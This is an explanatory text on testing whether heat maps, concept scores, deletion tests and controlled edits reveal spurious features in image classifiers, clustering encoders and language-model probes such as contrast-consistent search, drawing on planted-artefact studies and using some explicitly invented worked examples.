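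The z-score doesn't depend on names, but it works better for rare shortcuts than for those that dominate the training data, which it can miss. Suppose the text mark contributes 9 to the pneumonia score whenever it is present. If 95 of 100 pneumonia X-rays in the reference set have the mark, the average contribution is 8.55 and the standard deviation is 1.96. A healthy X-ray with the mark then has a z of only 0.2, so the component isn't flagged. If only 5 of the 100 had the mark, z would be 4.4 and the component would be flagged.

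Someone who looks at the images behind the component named "pneumonia" would probably notice the text mark. So it makes sense to inspect some of the components that pass, especially the most influential, as well as those the method flags.

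## Testing the explanation and confirming the suspected feature

A heat map or a component's name can point to the wrong feature, so explanations need to be tested. To test one, researchers plant an artefact in the training data, train a model to rely on it, and check whether the explanation reveals it. They also need models that ignore the artefact, to see how often the explanation raises a false alarm.

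### Planting a tag, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three artefacts: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They paired each artefact with a single class. For example, the tag marked the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

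To check whether a model had learned an artefact, the team added the artefact to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many it then put in the artefact's class. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% of the images changed to that class, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every class and all three artefacts.

They tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Heat maps**, made with four methods.
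- **Concept scores**, which measure how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images.
- **Influential examples**, the training images that most affected a prediction.

For images with the artefact, the team compared each spurious model's heat map with a map of the artefact alone. Their similarity measure is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. The heat maps scored 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag but only 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. An appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on one of the blur models, so it is uncertain how badly the heat maps failed on the blur.

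Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes if the user thought to test for them, but did poorly on the blur even then. Influential examples helped only if the user started from an image that contained the artefact. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations can confirm a visible artefact that someone already suspects, but don't reliably reveal an unknown one.

### Heat maps of a tag that the model ignores

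The false alarms are at least as worrying. The team also made heat maps of tagged images for the normal models, which ignore the tag. These are the similarities to the tag for the dog photographs:

| Heat map method | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradient** | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| **SmoothGrad** | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| **Integrated gradients** | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| **Guided backpropagation** | 0.88 | 0.81 |

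The gradient is the rate at which the score changes with each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation passes only positive signals back through the network. With all four methods, the two kinds of model gave nearly the same result, and the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better when the model ignored the tag. The gap was wider on the X-rays, but the normal models' maps still scored 0.41 to 0.63.

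So a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model uses the tag. The study did not test LRP, which may do better or worse, and it explained only classifiers, not clusters or similarities. Relying on LRP to explain clusters or similarities would require running the same test there.

### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible artefacts and others did not. These are the median answers:

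| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictions only** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **SmoothGrad heat maps** | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Concept scores** | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **Influential examples** | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the spurious model. The paper treats the other results as failures, which seems slightly harsh because the explanations did raise some doubt, though not enough to stop anyone from using the model. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same.

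### Training a classifier to read explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity measure is hard to interpret. When they tried it on artificial heat maps, perfect maps scored 1.000 and maps of pure noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues, however, report a near-zero value for random images, so the measure seems to depend heavily on the kind of images compared.

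Their alternative is to train a classifier to tell from an explanation whether it came from a spurious model:

1. For each artefact, train 100 spurious models and 100 clean ones.
2. Make explanations with 70 models of each kind, and train the classifier on them.
3. Make explanations with the other 60 models, using new images.
4. Record how often the classifier is right. This share is the score, and guessing gives 0.5.

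The team used two collections of computer-generated shapes and planted a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image:

| Explanation | dSprites: square, stripe, noise | 3dshapes: square, stripe, noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Heat maps** | 0.80, 0.83, 0.72 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 |
| **Influential examples** | 0.89, 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.87, 0.70 |
| **Concepts** | 0.72, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.60, 0.72, 0.57 |

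On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on heat maps of images that had no artefact and belonged to unrelated classes. A person could see nothing unusual in these maps. Explanations can therefore contain a lot of information about an artefact in a form that people can't read.

The paper's subtitle goes too far in saying that explanations may help to detect "unknown" spurious correlations. The classifier was trained on 70 models with the same artefact it was meant to detect. A hospital with one encoder and no idea what might be wrong with it has no such training set. The two studies are compatible, since one measures what people notice and the other measures what a classifier trained on a known artefact can extract.

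*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) reports that two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, tend to justify a model's output rather than show how the model reached it. This happened on synthetic tables, images and text, particularly when the data contained spurious correlations. The paper's remedy, which changes the inputs and checks the effect on the output, reduced the problem by only 1.8% on average.

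### Randomising the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a heat map that stays the same when the weights change can't show what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests for this by replacing the weights with random numbers and comparing the heat maps from before and after. The test can randomise all the layers at once, randomise them cumulatively, or randomise one layer at a time while leaving the others unchanged.

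Suppose a model's score is 1·o + 9·t, where o is lung opacity and t is a text mark. For an X-ray with both, a correct map gives 1 to the opacity and 9 to the mark. If we replace the weights with random ones, such as 4 and −2, the correct map changes to 4 and −2. A method that only traces the edges in the image would highlight the same outlines both times and fail the test.

According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods in the 2018 paper fully passed both this test and a related one that retrains the network on random labels. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation among the methods that don't depend on the weights. Guided backpropagation also matched the planted tag best in the dog photographs, probably because a tag has sharp edges, which the method highlights whether or not the model uses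 them.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail the test for reasons other than ignoring the weights. It points out that the original tests used maps without signs, which show only the size of each contribution. If the weights 1 and 9 became −1 and −9, the contributions would change sign, but the map would look the same.

The choice of images also matters. For a white digit on a black background, any method that multiplies by pixel brightness assigns zero to the background, so the map resembles the digit whatever the model's weights are.

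Passing the test rules out only one fault. A method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would still pass, because the pattern would change with the weights. To apply the test to clusters, researchers can randomise the encoder, recompute the clusters and compare the heat maps for the same inputs.

### Deleting the highest-ranked features

Deleting features in the order a heat map ranks them, from most to least important, tests that ranking. Pixel-flipping, which Kauffmann and colleagues used on handwritten digits, is one version of this test. Suppose the evidence for a cluster is 12, and a heat map attributes 9 to the text mark, 2 to the opacity and 1 to the edge of a rib. If the evidence is a simple sum, deleting the features in this order lowers it to 3, then 1, then 0. Deleting them in the reverse order lowers it to 11, then 9, then 0. The ranking is supported if the evidence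 falls much more steeply in the heat map's order than in a random order.

A steep fall in the evidence when the top feature is deleted doesn't show whether that feature is a wanted one, because deletion treats the mark and the opacity alike. Deletion can also miss a feature that has a substitute. Suppose the evidence is 10 if an X-ray has an opacity, a mark or both, and 0 if it has neither. For an X-ray with both, deleting either one alone leaves the evidence at 10, and deleting both lowers it to 0. Features that usually occur together should therefore be deleted both separately and together.

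Another problem is that a pixel has no natural "missing" value. If someone covers a text mark with a grey rectangle, the network's output may change because of the rectangle rather than the missing text. Researchers call this error missingness bias, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) is about correcting it. A simple precaution is to cover an equally large area elsewhere in the image and compare the two effects. Retraining the model on images with the features covered puts the rectangles in its training data, but the result then describes a new model, which may rely on a substitute feature.

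### The controlled edit

The most direct way to confirm a suspicion is to change the suspected feature, keep everything else the same, and see what happens. For a representation, the procedure is:

1. Choose inputs at random, some with the feature and some without it.
2. Make a copy of each and add or remove the feature.
3. Make another copy with a control edit, a change of similar size that shouldn't matter, such as different text in the same corner.
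4. Run all copies through the same encoder, and keep the cluster centres and the downstream model fixed. If k-means runs again, the centres may move and hide the effect.
5. Compare the changes in similarity, cluster assignment and accuracy with those from the control edit.

The right control depends on the suspected feature. Different text in the same corner tests whether this particular mark matters, while a plain patch there tests whether the presence of any text matters.

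In the following invented example, 50 patients have a lung opacity and 50 do not. Each patient's X-ray exists in two versions, one with a text mark and one without. The table shows how many X-rays land in the mostly-pneumonia cluster:

| | With text mark | Without text mark |
|---|---|---|
| **50 patients with an opacity** | 48 (96%) | 15 (30%) |
| **50 patients without an opacity** | 37 (74%) | 2 (4%) |

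Adding the mark raises the share by 66 percentage points for patients with an opacity and by 70 points for the others, an average of 68. The share is higher for patients with an opacity than for the others, by 22 points with the mark and 26 points without it, an average of 24. The clusters therefore reflect both features, but mainly the mark. With 50 patients per row, the 66- and 70-point effects are each uncertain by roughly 13 points either way.

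The comparison between columns is stronger evidence than the comparison between rows because it uses the same patients, so only the mark can explain the difference. The rows contain different patients, and those with an opacity may also be older or may have been lying down for the X-ray.

The similarity between an input's representations before and after an edit can reveal an effect even if no input changes cluster. But in a real encoder, every edit moves the representation a little, so the distance is informative only when compared with the distance for the control edit.

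For accuracy, the choice of edit makes a large difference. These are the results for the invented collection of 200 X-rays, if each model's two clusters serve as its diagnoses:

| Edit | Opacity model | Text model |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 95% | 95% |
| **Add the mark to every X-ray** | 95% | 50% |
| **Remove every mark** | 95% | 50% |
| **Swap: remove existing marks, add missing ones** | 95% | 5% |

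Swapping gives the clearest result because it reverses the link between the mark and the disease. Overall accuracy can hide much of an effect, as it did when Kauffmann and colleagues added a logo to the trucks, so it is best to report how many predictions changed and in which direction.

An edit can also apply to a processing step, such as the resizing that made their detector miss more defects.

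### Edits that change more than intended

A pasted text mark may have sharper edges than a real one, and erasing a mark may leave a smooth patch that no scanner would produce. The encoder could react to these traces. If several methods of adding and removing the mark give similar results, the traces are a less likely explanation. Real image pairs are better still, such as the scans that Carloni and colleagues made of the same tissue specimens on six machines.

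Some features can't be edited without changing others. Shrinking the outline of a brain also changes the tissue inside it, and making a face look older changes the skin, the hair and the shape of the jaw. Such an edit tests several features together. Comparing matched patients avoids unnatural images, but can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

Text has the same difficulty, because removing a word usually changes the meaning. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested edits on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used another language model to propose suspicious patterns as short computer tests, such as whether the second sentence contains a negation. They kept ten patterns that were linked to one of the answers.

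GPT-4o then rewrote examples until a pattern was gone, while a different model checked that the correct answer had not changed. A pattern counted as confirmed if removing it clearly lowered the probability of the answer it was linked to. Nine of the ten patterns were confirmed with BERT and six with RoBERTa.

One pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high with this pattern as without it, but removing it had no confirmed effect on either model. So a strong correlation between a pattern and a label in the data does not prove that a model relies on the pattern.

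In a check of 100 rewritten examples, 94 kept their correct answer. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their edits can't hold every other property fixed. When an example contained more than one pattern, they removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

They repeated the test on film reviews, where the patterns were words that express approval or disapproval. None of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect. They count this as a success, because such words are what the task is about. But the result doesn't show that BERT ignores these words, because a rewritten review must express the same opinion in other words, which the model can use instead.

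### Looking for knowledge and finding bananas

Controlled edits can also test methods that search representations without labels, such as *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). Burns and colleagues introduced CCS in 2022 to find out what a language model knows. CCS doesn't use labels written by people because those would only reflect what people believe.

CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model computes a representation of each text, and CCS subtracts the average of all "Yes" texts from the "Yes" texts and does the same for "No". It then trains a probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising

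loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The hope was that few features other than truth would meet both conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Suppose half of the questions end with the word "Banana" and half with "Shed". A probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every "Banana" question, and the reverse for every "Shed" question, has a loss of 0 even though it uses no information about the answers. The proof does not show that training will find such a probe.

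To see what training does find, the researchers used film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, CCS, k-means and a method based on PCA all separated the reviews well in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. K-means, PCA and many of the 50 CCS probes had sorted the prompts by the added word instead. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights.

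A classifier trained with labels still worked well, so the representation still contained the sentiment, but the added word was more prominent. Unlike the text mark on the invented X-rays, the word was not correlated with the correct answer. An unwanted feature can therefore determine the clusters even if it doesn't help predict the answer, as long as it accounts for enough of the variation.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried more realistic distractions:

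- **A stated opinion.** The prompt said that Alice, an expert, thought the review was positive, or negative, at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment.
- **An implied opinion.** Example answers showed that Alice always answers wrongly when a text is about a company. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer. K-means and PCA mostly gave the correct one.
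- **Different wording.** On a set of questions about common misconceptions, an instruction to interpret each question literally raised accuracy, though it shouldn't matter to a method that detects knowledge.

The effects were weaker in a model with further training to follow instructions, where Alice's opinion had to appear several times. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that the probes may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than tracking her opinion itself. The edit shows that the added sentence controls the result, but not which property of the sentence is responsible.

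### Later tests on language models

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues found a partial remedy (*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, 2024). They average the two representations in each pair, cluster these averages and subtract each cluster's average instead of the overall average. If the clusters separate prompts with "Banana" from those with "Shed", this removes much of the difference between the words. On another model, Mistral-7B, with random words in the prompts, the method raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 and that of the PCA method from 0.51 to 0.81, compared with 0.94 for a classifier trained with labels. They could not reproduce the result about Alice's implied opinion in three other models, so it may be specific to Chinchilla.

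In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) explain why CCS follows prominent features. The second term of the CCS loss rewards extreme probabilities, which are easiest to reach along directions where the representations vary a lot. CCS was nearly perfect on simple statements about cities, but unreliable on datasets where the two texts in a pair differed in more than one feature.

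Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues ran the most recent test, which covers more methods, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They gave Llama 3.1 8B correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems and planted a feature in one of the two at random. When the feature was a character agreeing with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense changed it by less than 2.

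They also used political statements labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were accurate, nearly all methods still sorted them more by political leaning than by accuracy.

An unsupervised method can also fail because the wanted feature is too faint. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no access to this rule, and the method did no better than guessing.

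Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people use unsupervised methods mainly where they have no labels to check against. The same applies to clusters of medical images. Planting a feature in the inputs is an easy test because it needs no retraining. If a faint printed dot, added at random, changes the clusters from an existing encoder, a real mark could change them too.

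### How much each result is worth

A result is strong evidence if it is much more likely when the model relies on the feature than when it doesn't. In terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(result if the model relies on it) / P(result if it doesn't)

Planted artefacts provide the two probabilities. The detection rate is the share of models relying on an artefact for which the check reveals it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean models for which the check wrongly points to it. The following rates are invented, and the chance that the model relies on the feature is 20% before any check:

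| Check | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance after a finding | Chance after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heat maps, visible mark** | 80% | 40% | 33% | 8% |
| **Heat maps, faint blur** | 30% | 25% | 23% | 19% |
| **Controlled edit** | 90% | 5% | 82% | 3% |

Neither result changes much for the faint blur, so the heat maps are hardly worth making. The evidence from several checks can be multiplied together only if their errors are independent, so two heat map methods that both highlight sharp edges provide little more evidence than one.

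In practice, this suggests the following rule:

| Result | What it is worth |
|---|---|
| **A heat map highlights the suspected feature** | A reason to run a controlled edit |
| **Heat maps look the same with random weights** | A reason to discard the maps, unless missing signs or the choice of images explain it |
| **Deleting the top features lowers the score more than deleting random ones** | Moderate evidence for the ranking |
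| **The edit changes the output and the control edit doesn't** | Strong evidence, for this encoder and this kind of input |
| **The edit changes nothing** | Good evidence against reliance, if there were enough inputs and no substitute feature |
| **A search for unknown features finds nothing** | Only as much as the search's record with planted features of the same kind |

The last row matters most, because a search that finds nothing is easy to mistake for proof that nothing is there. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the failure of every attempted probe is strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent. That is reasonable if the probes cover the plausible forms the information could take. But Ravuru and Srivastava tested 95 candidate patterns in one set of human preference data and found none significant. They acknowledge that they can't tell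 whether the data contain no such pattern or only patterns their tests can't express.

A team that finds nothing should report which planted features its search detected and which it missed. One person should plant the features and another should search for them, because Adebayo and colleagues' participants did better when they knew what to look for. If the search found nine of ten printed marks but only one of ten faint noise patterns, finding nothing is good evidence that no printed mark matters, but almost no evidence about such noise.
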